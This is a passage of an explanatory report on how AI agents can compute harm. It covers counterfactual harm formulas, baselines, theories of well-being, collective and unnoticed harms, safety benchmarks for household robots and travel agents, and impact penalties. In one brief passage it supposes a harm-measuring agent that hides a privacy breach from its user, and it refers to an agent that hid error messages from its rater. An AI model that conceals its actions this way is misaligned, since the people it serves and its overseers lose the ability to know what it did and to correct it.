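The large effect of the ethical travel company fits this explanation too. The agent can infer what its employer wants from the company's values, so an agent that only followed its employer's wishes would book fewer bullfights. It would also book fewer if the prompt simply reminded it that animals could suffer. The same ambiguity applies to the moral briefing in HarvestBench, where a model might spare a pig because the pig matters or because morality is scored.

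Deferring to the user is a much weaker explanation for the household results. A person who asks a robot to close the microwave almost certainly doesn't want it to hit the cat. If agents caused harm mainly because they took it to be the user's choice, they should cause it most often when the instruction states the harm openly, but in LBJ-Bench that was when they caused it least often. An openly harmful request may also trigger a trained refusal, so the comparison can't rule out that agents sometimes defer. But it suggests that most of the harm in the hidden scenes happened because the agents did not connect an ordinary request with the danger in the picture.

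TAC can't show whether agents notice victims when booking travel, because it scores only the final purchase and its prompt presents the agent as an automated service that books without asking follow-up questions. An agent that considered the bull but left the decision to the user gets the same score as one that never considered it. Researchers could distinguish the two by letting the agent message the user before it pays and checking whether the message mentions what happens to the bull.

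## Defining harm so that a machine can compute it

An agent that notices a child near its path must still judge whether its action would harm the child, and how much. People usually do this without a definition, but an engineer who wants a machine to weigh harm against its other goals needs a definition the machine can compute. Most attempts start from the counterfactual comparative account of harm, under which an action harms a person if they would have been better off without it, and benefits them if they would have been worse off. The sprayer harms the children because they would have breathed clean air if it had not sprayed the last strip.

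In *Counterfactual harm*, Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) turned this account into a formula. They use a structural causal model, in which a fixed function computes each variable from its direct causes and a random factor from outside the model. For a patient, the variables might be treatment and survival, and an allergy might be a random factor. To find out what would have happened to the same patient under another treatment, they keep the random factors the same, change the treatment and run the functions again.

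The formula compares the agent's action a with a baseline action a₀. If a led to outcome y, the harm is:

h(a, y) = Σ P(y* | a, y) × max{0, U(a₀, y*) − U(a, y)}

U measures how well off the person is. The sum runs over every outcome y* that the baseline could have produced, and P(y* | a, y) is the probability that it would have produced y*, given what actually happened. Taking the maximum with zero leaves out cases where the person would have been worse off under the baseline, which count as benefits. To compare actions before choosing one, the agent averages h over each action's possible outcomes.

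### Two treatments with the same survival rate

Richens and colleagues illustrate the formula with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment A cures 60% of the patients who would otherwise die, and hurts nobody. Treatment B cures everyone except the 20% of patients who have a fatal allergy to it. In their model, a patient's chance of recovering naturally, of responding to A and of being allergic to B are independent, which gives these figures for 100 typical patients:

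| Patients | Untreated | With A | With B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Live | Live | Live |
| 10 | Live | Live | Die |
| 24 | Die | Live | Live |
| 6 | Die | Live | Die |
| 16 | Die | Die | Live |
| 4 | Die | Die | Die |

Of 100 patients, 80 survive with either treatment. If the baseline is no treatment, and survival counts as 1 and death as 0, the expected harm of treatment A is zero, because everyone who dies after taking it would have died anyway. The expected harm of treatment B is 0.1, because it kills ten patients who would have recovered on their own. B still matches A's survival rate because it saves 40 patients who would have died untreated, ten more than A.

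Expected benefit minus expected harm always equals the difference in average well-being between the action and the baseline. An agent that maximises average well-being will therefore accept one more death from the treatment for one more life saved. Richens and colleagues propose that the agent instead maximise U − λh, where U is well-being, h is harm and λ is the agent's harm aversion. Any λ above zero favours treatment A. With λ = 0.5, treatment B would match A if it raised survival to 85% while still killing only ten patients who would have lived.

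They say doctors systematically prefer A, but one could disagree with that preference because a patient who doesn't know which row of the table applies to them has an 80% chance of surviving with either treatment. The case for A rests on the view that killing someone who would have lived is worse than failing to save someone who is dying.

### Why survival rates don't reveal the harm

A clinical trial would not distinguish the two treatments. Each patient receives only one treatment, so the trial gives the total for each column of the table (50, 80 and 80 survivors) but not the rows. The totals would be the same if all 20 patients who die after taking B would also have died untreated, in which case B harms nobody, or if all 20 would have lived, in which case B kills all 20. The same range is possible for A.

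Narrowing the range requires other knowledge, such as the fact that A cannot kill anyone. When an agent lacks such knowledge, Richens and colleagues suggest penalising the greatest harm consistent with the data. This keeps the agent cautious, but it treats A and B alike, since each might kill up to 20 people who would otherwise have lived.

Their main theorem rests on the same gap in the data. A factual objective scores actions and outcomes without considering what would have happened otherwise. They note that all standard machine learning uses such objectives. They call an action strictly harmful if another action would leave people at least as well off on average with less expected harm. They prove that for any factual objective, some change in how actions lead to outcomes can make an agent that maximises the objective choose a strictly harmful action. Retraining the agent after the change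 doesn't prevent this. The theorem needs a baseline action and at least two others, and it assumes that no action is so attractive in itself that its worst outcome is as good as another action's best.

Two hospitals show how the proof works. At the first, the treatments behave as in the table. At the second, A kills ten people who would have lived and B kills none, but survival is still 80% with each. A factual objective gives each treatment the same score at both hospitals, so an agent whose objective leads it to pick A at the first will also pick A at the second. A designer could train the agent on feedback from doctors who penalise deaths after B more heavily, but that would only help at the first hospital.

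The theorem shows that a harmful change exists, but not that one is likely. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent maximising U − λh never chooses a strictly harmful action, provided it has the correct causal model. Since survival is the same at both hospitals, this agent too would need other evidence, such as allergy tests, to discover that it had moved between them.

### Harm aversion in an investment and a drug dose

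Avoiding harm is different from avoiding risk. In another of their examples, Alice has invested $80 and expects a return of about $100, give or take $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by up to 20, cancel it and return the $80, or make a trade that adds $10 to whatever she would have received. An assistant that maximises the expected return multiplies the investment by 20. One that penalises variable returns never makes the trade, however strong the penalty, because adding $10 doesn't make the return less variable. With a strong enough penalty, it cancels the investment. A sufficiently harm-averse assistant makes the trade, which can't leave Alice worse off than if it had done nothing.

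Richens and colleagues also applied their formula to aripiprazole, an antipsychotic, using a model that other researchers had fitted to clinical trials. The model predicts how much a patient's symptoms improve at each daily dose, and the baseline is no drug. The dose with the best average effect is 19.3 mg. With λ = 100, the best dose falls to 17.3 mg. Lowering the dose enough to give up 2% of the average improvement removes 90% of the expected harm.

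There was very little harm for the lower dose to remove. With the paper's published parameters, the expected harm at 19.3 mg is about 0.005 points on the symptom scale, compared with an average improvement of about 10.4 points. Roughly one patient in 240 would have worse symptoms at that dose than without the drug, compared with about one in 800 at 17.3 mg. The calculation assumes that everything else that affects a patient's symptoms would have had the same effect without the drug, which the trials can't confirm. Because U is the symptom score alone, a side effect that left the score unchanged would not count as harm.

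### Cases that break the simple comparison

Philosophers have found many cases in which comparing what happened with what would have happened gives odd results. In 2012 Ben Bradley called harm "a Frankensteinian jumble" and recommended replacing the concept. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, try to rescue it with a different definition. On their account, an action harms a person under two conditions:

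1. The person ends up below a default level of well-being.
2. The action, as opposed to some available alternative, caused this outcome instead of a better one.

Their test for causation lets one hold some facts as they actually were while imagining the alternative. They call the harm strict if, in addition, the alternative would not have left the person worse off when those facts are free to change.

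Suppose Alice steals Bob's golf clubs a moment before Eve would have stolen them. Bob would have lost them anyway, so a simple comparison with what would have happened without Alice's theft implies that she did not harm him. Richens and colleagues avoid this result by calculating direct harm, which ignores the effect of Alice's theft on Eve. If Alice had held back and Eve had still stolen nothing, Bob would have his clubs, so the theft harmed him. Beckers and colleagues reach a similar verdict about Batman, who dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a flaming cannonball hits his body. They hold fixed the fact that the cannonball did not kill him, so he would have lived without the heart attack, and the heart attack harmed him.

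Holding facts fixed can also make a definition count an act as harmful when it seems not to be. Richens and colleagues imagine an officer who decides not to rescue a drowning soldier, whom an enemy sharpshooter then kills. The officer could not have saved him, because a second sharpshooter would have killed the soldier during any rescue attempt. Under Beckers and colleagues' definition, the officer still harmed the soldier, because the rescue would have succeeded if we hold fixed the fact that the second sharpshooter never fired.

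Neither approach helps much when two causes act together and each is enough to cause the harm. Suppose sprayers on neighbouring farms each send enough pesticide over the hedge to make a child ill, and a double dose makes the illness no worse. If either sprayer had stopped, the other would still have made the child ill. Under both definitions, the sprayers harm the child as a pair but not individually. Each could correctly calculate, by either definition, that its own spraying was harmless, so engineers would have to calculate the harm for the sprayers as a group.

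Sometimes a harm prevents a worse one. Beckers and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is eight seconds from hitting a stationary car, while its driver, Bob, would need ten seconds to take over. The car steers into a safety fence, which injures Bob less than the collision would have. They count this as harm but not strict harm, so the manufacturer can admit that the car harmed Bob and argue that the harm was justified. Bob thinks he could have swerved in time if the car had alerted him. If he is right, and the model includes alerting him as an option, the harm is strict.

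For such cases, Richens and colleagues distinguish the direct harm from the total harm, which includes the effect of preventing something worse. They compare a thief who takes $1 from Bob, and so stops a better thief from taking $2, with someone who shoots Bob to spare him from being tortured to death. The two cases have the same causal structure, yet only the thief seems to harm Bob. They resolve this by using direct harm for the thief and total harm for the shooting. Beckers and colleagues object that this lets people tailor the result, and they want a principled way of choosing which effects to ignore. The objection is serious for a machine, because the kind of harm it should calculate would have to be settled before it acts.

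The simple comparison also counts every failure to do someone a kindness as a harm. If Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but keeps them, Robin is worse off than he would otherwise have been. Neither definition counts this as harm if the baseline action is Batman keeping the clubs or the default level is Robin having no clubs. Both can still count it as harm when Robin has a reasonable complaint, for example if he is Batman's caddy and has received new clubs every season.

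But a default level can be hard to set when several people are involved. Richens and colleagues suppose that Alice keeps her golf club, not knowing that Eve plans to rob Bob and would be scared off if he were holding it. For Eve's robbery to count as harm, Bob's default level must be higher than his level after the robbery. Alice's decision then counts as harm too, because giving Bob the club would have prevented the robbery.

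| Case | Simple comparison | Richens and colleagues | Beckers and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice robs Bob just before Eve would have | No harm | Direct harm only | Harm |
| Two sprayers each make the same child ill | Only together | Only together | Only together |
| A car hits a fence to avoid a worse crash | No harm | Direct harm only | Harm, and strict if there was a better option |
| Batman keeps his golf clubs | Harm | Depends on the baseline action | Depends on the default level |

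### The choice of baseline

The choice of baseline can also determine which of the two treatments looks safer. For the same 100 patients, the table below shows how many die after each action but would have lived under the baseline.

| Action | Compared with no treatment | Compared with A | Compared with B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0 | 30 | 40 |
| A | 0 | 0 | 16 |
| B | 10 | 16 | 0 |

If a hospital takes its usual treatment as the baseline, that treatment automatically counts as harmless. A harm-averse agent at a hospital that already used treatment B would then keep using it. The argument for treatment A works only if the agent compares both treatments with doing nothing.

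Richens and colleagues argue that a question about harm usually implies its own baseline, and they offer no general rule for choosing one. When people ask whether a medicine is harmful, they normally mean compared with not taking it. If a doctor ignores guidelines that require treatment A, the natural comparison is with giving A, and withholding it harms 30 patients in 100. A passer-by with no duty to treat anyone harms nobody by walking on. This seems right about how people talk, but when nobody has asked the machine a question, someone still has to give it a baseline.

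Beckers and colleagues describe a doctor who follows the guidelines and prescribes a medicine that gives the patient a terrible allergic reaction. If following the guidelines is the baseline, the doctor did no harm, which is absurd. Richens and colleagues reply that a baseline is only a point of comparison and need not be the right thing to do, so in this case the prescription should be compared with no treatment.

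A default level of well-being avoids this problem, but the result then depends on which alternatives the model includes. Suppose the default is survival and the doctor can choose A, B or neither. Under Beckers and colleagues' definition, A harms the 16 patients who die after taking it but would have lived with B. B also harms 16, so the two treatments count as equally harmful. Richens and colleagues object that this makes a less effective medicine count as a harmful one.

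Another complication arises when an agent has more than two options. When comparing two actions, *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes the share of people who would be worse off under one of them from the average amount they would lose. Counting people can lead to a circle, in which each action leaves most people worse off than another would. In this invented example, three drugs add different numbers of years to the lives of three equal groups of patients.

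| Group | Drug P | Drug Q | Drug R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 |

Switching everyone from drug P to drug Q leaves one group worse off, and switching them back leaves two groups worse off, so Q seems less harmful than P. By the same reasoning, R is less harmful than Q, and P is less harmful than R. An agent that compared the drugs in pairs could cycle through them forever. It avoids this if it adds up the years lost instead of the people who lose them, because the less harmful drug in each pair is then always the one with the better average.

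In *Counterfactual Harm*, Sawant and Stensrud (2025) describe a circle of this kind among three tuberculosis treatments. They recommend defining harm by expected utility, without reference to what would otherwise have happened to the same patient. This guarantees a consistent ranking, but it also makes A and B equal again, so anyone who thinks A is the better treatment will want to keep some version of the counterfactual comparison.

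### What an agent needs to apply the definition

Despite their differences, both definitions require the agent to have three things:

- a causal model that includes the affected person and the ways in which the action could reach them;
- a measure of how well off that person is, which is difficult because philosophers disagree about what makes a life go well;
- a baseline, in the form of an action to compare with or a default level of well-being.

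An agent usually misses a harm because its causal model is wrong or incomplete. If the sprayer's model leaves out the children, their health can't differ between spraying and waiting, so the calculated harm is zero. Raising the sprayer's harm aversion, λ, changes nothing because λ is multiplied by zero. The calculated harm is also zero if the model includes the children but has the droplets falling straight down.

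A sprayer that has data only on how often children are behind the hedge can calculate an average harm, but that average is the same every morning, so it can't identify the mornings when spraying is dangerous. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up assumes the agent observes all the relevant variables, which isn't true when the agent doesn't perceive a harm.

The measure of well-being can fail even if the causal model is perfect. In Richens and colleagues' formula, U is again the user's measure, so the computed harm to the children is zero if the farmer doesn't care about them. To protect them, the designer would have to give the sprayer a separate measure for each person it might affect.

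A bad baseline can also hide the harm. If the designer chose the farm's usual spraying routine as the baseline, a sprayer that followed the routine would by definition count as harmless, even with an accurate forecast of the children's exposure. A designer could easily make this mistake, because the usual routine is a natural comparison for judging whether a new machine is an improvement.

Beckers and colleagues' definition also takes a lot of computation, because the agent has to search through its alternatives and the facts it might hold fixed. They expect the models that people use for questions of harm to be small enough for this search. Richens and colleagues doubt that, and point out that even their simple drug model has a continuous range of doses.

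### Inferring an agent's own estimate of harm

An overseer who wants to know how much harm an agent thinks it is doing can infer only a range from the agent's behaviour. Bellot and colleagues prove a theorem about how wide this range is. The theorem assumes that each person either does well or does badly, that observers know how often people do well after each decision, and that the agent's predictions match these rates.

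Let p₁ be the share of people who do well after the agent's decision and p₀ the share who do well under the baseline. The agent's estimate of expected harm is the probability, in its own model, that a person does badly but would have done well under the baseline. It must lie in this range:

max{0, p₀ − p₁} ≤ estimated harm ≤ min{p₀, 1 − p₁}

For treatment B compared with no treatment, p₁ is 0.8 and p₀ is 0.5, so the estimate lies between 0 and 0.2. One AI might believe that B never kills anyone who would have lived, and another that it kills 20 such patients in every 100, and both could prescribe it equally often with the same results. (The paper prints a different formula, which would give 0.3 to 0.5. That formula fits the share of patients who would survive either way, whereas the range above follows from the paper's own definition of harm.)

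The range is narrower when results are more extreme. If 99% of people do well after the agent's decision, its estimate can't be more than 0.01. If everyone does well under the baseline, the range shrinks to a single value. Suppose the children are always well when the sprayer leaves the last strip alone, and one of them falls ill on 2% of the mornings when it sprays. Under the theorem, the sprayer's estimate is then exactly 0.02.

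But someone would first have to record the children's health and connect it with the spraying. The theorem also assumes that the sprayer predicts their illness accurately. A sprayer with no children in its world model would calculate zero harm, and an observer who relied on the theorem would wrongly conclude that it had predicted the 2%.

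## Whose losses, and which losses, a model of harm must include

An agent can't use a formula for harm until someone decides what makes a life go better or worse, and which people and animals to include. These decisions are easy when a sprayer makes children ill, because almost everyone regards that as a harm. They are harder when a household robot sends video of a woman in her bedroom to a technician, who watches and deletes it. She never finds out, and nothing else in her life changes.

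### Harms the victim never notices

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* sorts theories of what is good for a person into three kinds. Hedonists think that only the balance of pleasure over pain matters. Desire theorists think that a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want. Objective list theorists think that some things, such as friendship or knowledge, are good for people apart from any pleasure they bring or desire they satisfy.

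| Account | Did the robot harm the woman? | What the robot would have to detect |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasure and pain | No, because her experiences are the same | What she feels, now and later |
| Satisfied desires | Yes, if she wanted nobody to watch her | What she wants, and who has seen the video |
| A list that includes privacy | Yes, even if she wouldn't have minded | Who has seen the video |

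A robot that watched her face for signs of distress would have roughly the right sensors for detecting harm as hedonism defines it. It would miss the harm that the other two accounts recognize, because that harm never shows on her face. To register it, the robot would have to track where its video goes.

Nagel (1970), in *Death*, describes a man whose friends betray him and ridicule him behind his back. Nagel thinks this is a misfortune for the man even if he never suffers as a result, contrary to the view that what you don't know can't hurt you. He argues that people are unhappy to discover a betrayal because it is bad to be betrayed, and that if the discovery were the only bad thing about it, their unhappiness would be hard to explain.

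A hedonist can at least count the risk that the woman finds out about the video. If that risk is 1% and her distress would count as 100, the expected harm is 1. If the robot hides the transfer well enough to cut the risk to 0.1%, the expected harm falls to 0.1. An agent that measured harm this way would have a reason to conceal what it had done, much like the agent that hid error messages from its rater.

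Hedonists can reply as they do to Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give you any experiences you liked, such as those of writing a great novel. Many people say they would refuse to plug in. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the hedonist's best answer is that people get more pleasure if they don't aim at it directly, so it makes sense for them to value real achievements for their own sake. A hedonist designer could similarly build a robot that protected privacy as if it mattered in itself, so the dispute about theory may make less difference to the design than it first appears.

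Desire theories appeal to economists because choices reveal preferences, whereas pleasure is hard to measure. This also makes them convenient for machines that learn from behaviour. But Derek Parfit imagined a free drug that gives no pleasure, makes you wake every morning with a strong desire for another dose, and causes severe suffering if you go without it. If well-being is the total of satisfied desires, taking up the drug improves your life, and an agent could score very well by this measure by creating cravings and then satisfying them.

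Desire theorists can avoid this by giving priority to what people want for their lives as a whole, or to what they would want if they knew all the facts. Someone who has lived in a monastery since early childhood may choose to stay only because he can't imagine another life. An agent that follows his choices will keep him there. To do better, it would have to work out what he would choose if he knew more.

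Nagel describes another case that would fool an agent looking only at the present. A brain injury leaves an intelligent man with the mind of a contented infant, and a carer meets all his remaining desires. He shows no distress and has no unmet requests. To recognize the misfortune, the agent would have to compare him with the man he was and the man he could have been by now.

An objective list can cover this case directly, but someone has to decide what goes on it. Critics call such theories elitist because they imply that a thing can be good for people who neither enjoy it nor want it. One reply is that a view about what is good for someone doesn't settle whether anyone may impose it. For example, a robot could treat exercise as good for its owner without making him exercise.

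The choice between the three accounts hardly matters for most physical injuries, which are painful, unwanted and a loss of health. It matters most for privacy violations, deception and manipulation, where an agent can leave its victim as happy as before.

### Harms too small to notice

Other harms go unnoticed because each one is tiny. They raise what Nefsky (2023), in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, calls the problem of collective impact. It arises when serious harm would be avoided or reduced if enough people made a certain choice, but no single person's choice seems to make a difference.

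In Parfit's best-known example, the Harmless Torturers, 1,000 torturers have 1,000 victims, each wired to a machine with 1,000 settings. Each torturer presses a button once, which raises every machine by one setting. No victim can feel the difference between one setting and the next, but the pain at the top setting is agonising.

If that agony counts as 1,000 units per victim and every setting adds one unit, a single press adds one unit for each of 1,000 people, which is as much pain in total as one victim's whole ordeal. All the presses together add a million units. An agent that calculated the harm of each press but ignored any change a victim couldn't feel would get zero every time, so its total for the day would also be zero.

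Some philosophers would defend the zeros by arguing that a pain cannot get worse if the person feeling it could not possibly notice. But if each setting is no worse than the one before, it seems to follow that the top setting is no worse than having the machine off, which is absurd.

Parfit at first thought that some wrongs have to be explained by what a group does together. In *What We Together Do* (Parfit, 1988), a rough draft, he withdrew this view and argued that the effects of each single act are enough to explain the wrong. One of his reasons is a case in which the torturers are on holiday and one torturer's innocent nephew presses the button. The machines are already half primed. His uncle says lightning did this, but it might have been other torturers. Parfit thinks it can't matter which, because the nephew does the same thing to the victims either way. If it is wrong for him to press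 the button when nobody else is involved, the wrong can't lie in belonging to a group. But many people think the nephew does nothing wrong, and they need another explanation of why the torturers do.

Kagan (2011) defends an answer based on risk. Suppose the pain jumps by ten units at every tenth setting and stays the same in between. A torturer who doesn't know how many others will press has a one in ten chance of causing a jump, so the expected extra pain for each victim is 1/10 × 10, or one unit, just as before. Gunnemyr objects that the victim may be unable to perceive these jumps either. If only perceptible differences matter, crossing such a threshold may do no harm that counts.

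Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, also argues against the appeal to expected consequences, partly because an average can mislead people who know more about their own situation. A torturer who knows that exactly 503 people will press, including himself, also knows that the pain would be the same without him. Parfit accepts that the effect of one more act can differ from the average effect.

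People often accept a tiny harm to others to get a clear benefit for themselves. Nefsky imagines that each torturer gets such a benefit from pressing the button. *When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020), a blog post on this variant, argues that the trade is either worth making every time or not worth making at all. If each press brings 1,500 units of benefit and causes 1,000 units of pain, then 1,000 presses bring 1.5 million units of benefit and cause a million units of pain. Anyone who finds that total unacceptable should doubt that the first press was worth it. This argument holds only if each press does about the same amount of harm.

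Identical machines make the problem both more serious and easier to solve. Suppose a valley has 1,000 sprayers running the same software. Each adds one unit of pesticide to the air around a school, where the children fall ill at 800 units. As with the two sprayers on neighbouring farms, no machine makes a difference alone, since the other 999 units would still make the children ill. Parfit says that in such cases people may act wrongly together even if none of them acts wrongly individually, judged by what actually happens. He adds that if holding back has no downside for them, each should do so as long as there is any chance that enough others will too.

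That chance is high among copies of the same program, because they will all make the same choice in the same conditions. The manufacturer who writes the rule therefore decides for the whole valley. It would be better to compare every copy spraying with every copy waiting, which shows that the rule makes the children ill. The small effect of each spraying is no excuse, just as a torturer who turned up one victim's machine 1,000 times could not be excused because no single turn hurt.

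### Harms without an identifiable victim

Suppose a sprayer falsifies its record of wind speeds and nobody falls ill that week. The false record still damages an institution, because inspectors use such records to decide which farms to visit, and if enough records are false, the inspections stop protecting anyone. It may be impossible to name the people who will suffer, but an agent could still count the damage as a small extra risk to everyone who relies on the inspectors, provided its world model includes inspectors and how they choose farms.

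It is less clear whether a group can be harmed over and above its members. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that philosophers have discussed whether it makes sense to speak of a group's well-being. If a group has no well-being of its own, harm to a village is just harm to the villagers, and an agent can add it up person by person. Otherwise, the agent could harm the village while leaving every villager as well off as before, for example by ending a festival that none of them would miss much.

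Future people raise a deeper problem for any formula that compares each person with how that same person would otherwise have fared. The comparison is straightforward if a sprayer contaminates a field and a child born next year falls ill from it, because that child would otherwise have been healthier. But large decisions also affect who is born. Suppose a planning system chooses a cheap farming policy that will poison a region's groundwater in a century. The policy also changes where people live and whom they marry, so after 100 years nobody alive would have existed under the clean policy. The people with poisoned water live 60 years on average, while the different people who would have had clean water would have lived 80.

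No one with poisoned water is worse off than they would have been, since otherwise they would never have lived. The formula therefore gives a harm of zero. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem. Nagel claims that anyone born much earlier than they were would have been someone else, and that never being born is not a misfortune for anybody. Both claims help create the problem. Some philosophers conclude that we have weaker reasons to avoid such outcomes, and others that the reasons are just as strong. A measure that compared average lifespans, regardless of who was alive, would register the loss of 20 years, but it would also rate treatments A and B from the earlier example as equally good. A designer who cares about both problems may need two measures.

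Nagel thinks the dead can be victims too, since breaking a promise made to someone on their deathbed injures the person who died. An agent that checked only for harm to living people would miss this injury.

### Which animals count

People also disagree about which beings can be harmed in a way that matters morally. The philosopher Joseph Raz held that things are ultimately good or bad because of what they contribute to human life. On this view, a sprayer that kills bees does harm if people lose honey or crops. Others extend the principle to any being whose life can go well or badly, so the harm to the bees might count for its own sake. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers of well-being favour a single account of well-being for all such beings, which would include animals and perhaps AI systems. Some argue for different accounts for humans and other animals.

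Even people who agree that an animal counts may disagree about how much. In one thought experiment, you choose between 80 years of a fulfilling human life and a barely sentient oyster's life that lasts as long as you like. Suppose a human year is worth 1,000 units of pleasure and an oyster year 0.01. If only the total matters, the oyster's life is better once it lasts more than 8 million years. By the same arithmetic, enough bees would outweigh a child.

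Some people accept this, but many say they would choose the human life however long the oyster lived. John Stuart Mill thought some pleasures are worth more than any amount of lesser ones. So someone can accept that the torturers' tiny harms add up to agony in one victim but deny that tiny losses in many simple creatures add up to the loss of a child.

Test designers have to choose which animals to include. For their test of travel agents, Brazilek and colleagues used only mammals and birds, whose sentience is widely recognised, and left fish, octopuses and insects for later work. They judged which activities were harmful themselves, following published welfare criteria, and still want independent experts to check their decisions. In the test of robot arms by Chang and colleagues, the animals at risk are kittens and puppies. The researchers had a source for how pets are poisoned, but added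 pets to the other kinds of accident themselves. Neither test covers insects, so a model could do well on both while giving no weight to harm to bees.

### Where builders get their lists of harms

Builders usually start from records of what has already gone wrong, and rarely from a theory of well-being. Chang and colleagues took their hazards mainly from British guidance on housing safety and an international guide to child safety in products. Both sources cover only injuries to people, so the researchers added property damage from home-insurance surveys.

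This gave them 57 specific hazards, of which they kept 17. They had already set aside 15 of the 21 hazard profiles in the housing guidance, including damp, cold, noise, lead and crowding, because these concern the building itself. They then removed hazards that a robot arm could not cause, such as theft, and those that the simulator could not show, such as gas leaks and chemical burns. They dropped hygiene entirely because the simulator could not show dirt. These were sensible choices for testing a robot arm, but a high score does not show whether an agent would register slow or invisible harms like pesticide drift.

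The ASIMOV benchmark in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) starts from reports from the emergency departments of about 100 American hospitals. One report describes a mother who meant to give her ten-year-old a liquid and gave her a teaspoon of synthetic dye instead. A language model used 338,265 cases recorded in 2023 to write scenes leading up to an injury, along with actions that would make the injury more or less likely. People then voted on whether some of the actions were undesirable.

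These records cover many accidents that a designer would never think of. But they include only people who went to an emergency department in one country, and only harms that staff could recognise and write down. If the children behind the hedge coughed a little that evening and developed asthma years later, the drift would probably not appear in the records.

For a later version, described in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) had five people label each written scene and kept only the 319 scenes on which the labelers agreed enough. The largest models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic at the time averaged 92.3% accuracy in identifying the likely type of injury, while the best score for judging how an action would change the risk was 74%. Filtering makes the labels more reliable but removes the contested harms, so these figures measure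 only how well models match people where people mostly agree.

Other builders ask people for their opinions directly. Park and colleagues, for example, had people in the United States and the United Kingdom rate everyday actions. Each kind of source depends on the judgement of different people.

| Source of the list | Whose judgement it reflects | What it tends to leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Housing and product standards | Officials and standards committees | Betrayal, breaches of privacy, harm to wild animals |
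| Insurance surveys | People who hold policies | Losses that nobody insures |
| Emergency-department records | Patients who sought help, and hospital staff | Slow illness, and distress without injury |
| Ratings and votes | Whoever the builders recruited | The views of the minority and of people nobody asked |

The first three sources are biased towards harms that someone noticed. The secret video of the woman in her bedroom would lead to no injury, claim or hospital visit. Opinion surveys can include such cases only if the person writing the questions thinks of them.

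### Acting when people disagree

A majority vote gives an agent an answer even when people disagree. ASIMOV marks a model wrong if it gives the minority's answer. This is reasonable when the question is whether to put a soft toy on a hot stove, but less so when it concerns a bullfight, which some people in Seville regard as part of their culture and others as cruelty.

Sermanet and colleagues propose written rules that people can read and change. They call a set of these rules a constitution and place it in the model's prompt. They don't recommend one constitution for everyone, because laws, cultures and workplaces differ. A factory might want its robots to freeze whenever a person comes near, but a hospital needs robots that can work around people.

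A language model drafts the rules, starting from imagined accidents. It then looks for situations in which a rule gives the wrong result and amends the rule, until it finds no more. For example, a ban on injuring people would stop a robot from performing life-saving surgery, so the amended rule requires it to minimise harm. Amending one constitution this way raised its agreement with people's votes from 68.7% to 80.6%, and the best constitution reached 84.3%. But "minimise harm" is useful only if the robot can already identify harms and compare them.

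Using local rules also requires deciding whose locality counts. A travel agent might serve a customer in Toronto who wants to see a bull killed in Seville, which leaves open which city's rules apply. And if a farmer writes the rules for his own sprayer, neighboring families have no say in them.

The agent could instead ask the people it might affect. One of the constitutions that Sermanet and colleagues generated includes a rule to obtain consent before acting. On a desire theory, asking resolves many apparent disagreements about harm, because a kitchen camera can be bad for a housemate who hates the idea and fine for another who wants it. The robot still has to decide what to do in a room they share. It also can't ask bees, people who don't exist yet, or children it hasn't detected.

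When asking is impossible, an agent can look for an action that is acceptable on every serious view. Parfit gives an example in which the uncertainty is about facts. Floodwater is rising, and ten miners are trapped together in one of two shafts, with equal odds of either. Closing one gate saves all ten if they are in the first shaft and none if they are in the second, and closing another gate does the reverse. Closing a third gate saves nine wherever they are. Closing the third gate is the right choice, even though one of the other two would certainly save all ten.

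A designer unsure whether bees matter could reason the same way. The numbers in this invented example are on one scale for both the crop's value and the harm to the bees.

| Plan | Value if bees don't matter | Value if they do |
|---|---|---|
| Spray at noon, when bees are foraging | 10 | −40 |
| Spray at dusk, when most are in the hive | 8 | 6 |
| Don't spray | 0 | 0 |

Because the farmer loses little by spraying at dusk, it is the best plan unless the designer is about 96% sure that bees don't matter. People who disagree about whether bees matter could therefore still agree to spray at dusk.

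The method is less helpful when there is no such compromise. If the choice is between spraying at noon and not spraying, the sprayer should go ahead only if the chance that bees matter is below 20%. Someone who thinks each bee matters far more could replace −40 with −40,000, and the chance would then have to be below 0.025%. A view that almost nobody holds could decide the question if its numbers were large enough. The designer therefore has to judge which views to include and how to put them on a common scale, and people who disagree about bees will probably disagree about those choices too.

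## Ways to protect people from harms an agent cannot perceive

A sprayer whose only camera points at the soil can't see children, so deciding that their losses count doesn't protect them. Engineers have two broad kinds of safeguard. The first, an impact measure, penalises the agent for how much it changes the world, so nobody has to list the possible harms in advance. The second brings in knowledge the agent lacks, from people, sensors, tool descriptions or a second model.

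### Penalising change

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write an impact measure as a penalty that the designer subtracts from the ordinary reward at each step:

r(s, a) − β × d(s_new; b)

The baseline b is a state used for comparison, such as the one that would have followed if the agent had done nothing. The function d measures how far the new state deviates from the baseline, and β sets the weight of the penalty. An agent making an omelette has to break eggs, and the reward for the omelette should outweigh the penalty for breaking them. Knocking over a vase to take a shorter path saves only a few steps, so the penalty should outweigh the benefit.

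Relative reachability measures deviation by the states that an action puts out of the agent's reach. Let R(x; y) be how easily the agent can get from state x to state y, from 0 if it never can to 1 if it is already there. With n possible states y, the measure is:

d(s; b) = (1/n) Σ max{0, R(b; y) − R(s; y)}

Suppose a room contains two vases and moving around takes no time. If the agent breaks one vase, it can no longer reach the half of all states in which that vase is whole, so the deviation is 0.5. Breaking both raises it to 0.75. An older measure depended only on whether the agent could return to the baseline. Breaking one vase already incurred the maximum penalty, so an agent that had broken one had no reason to spare the other.

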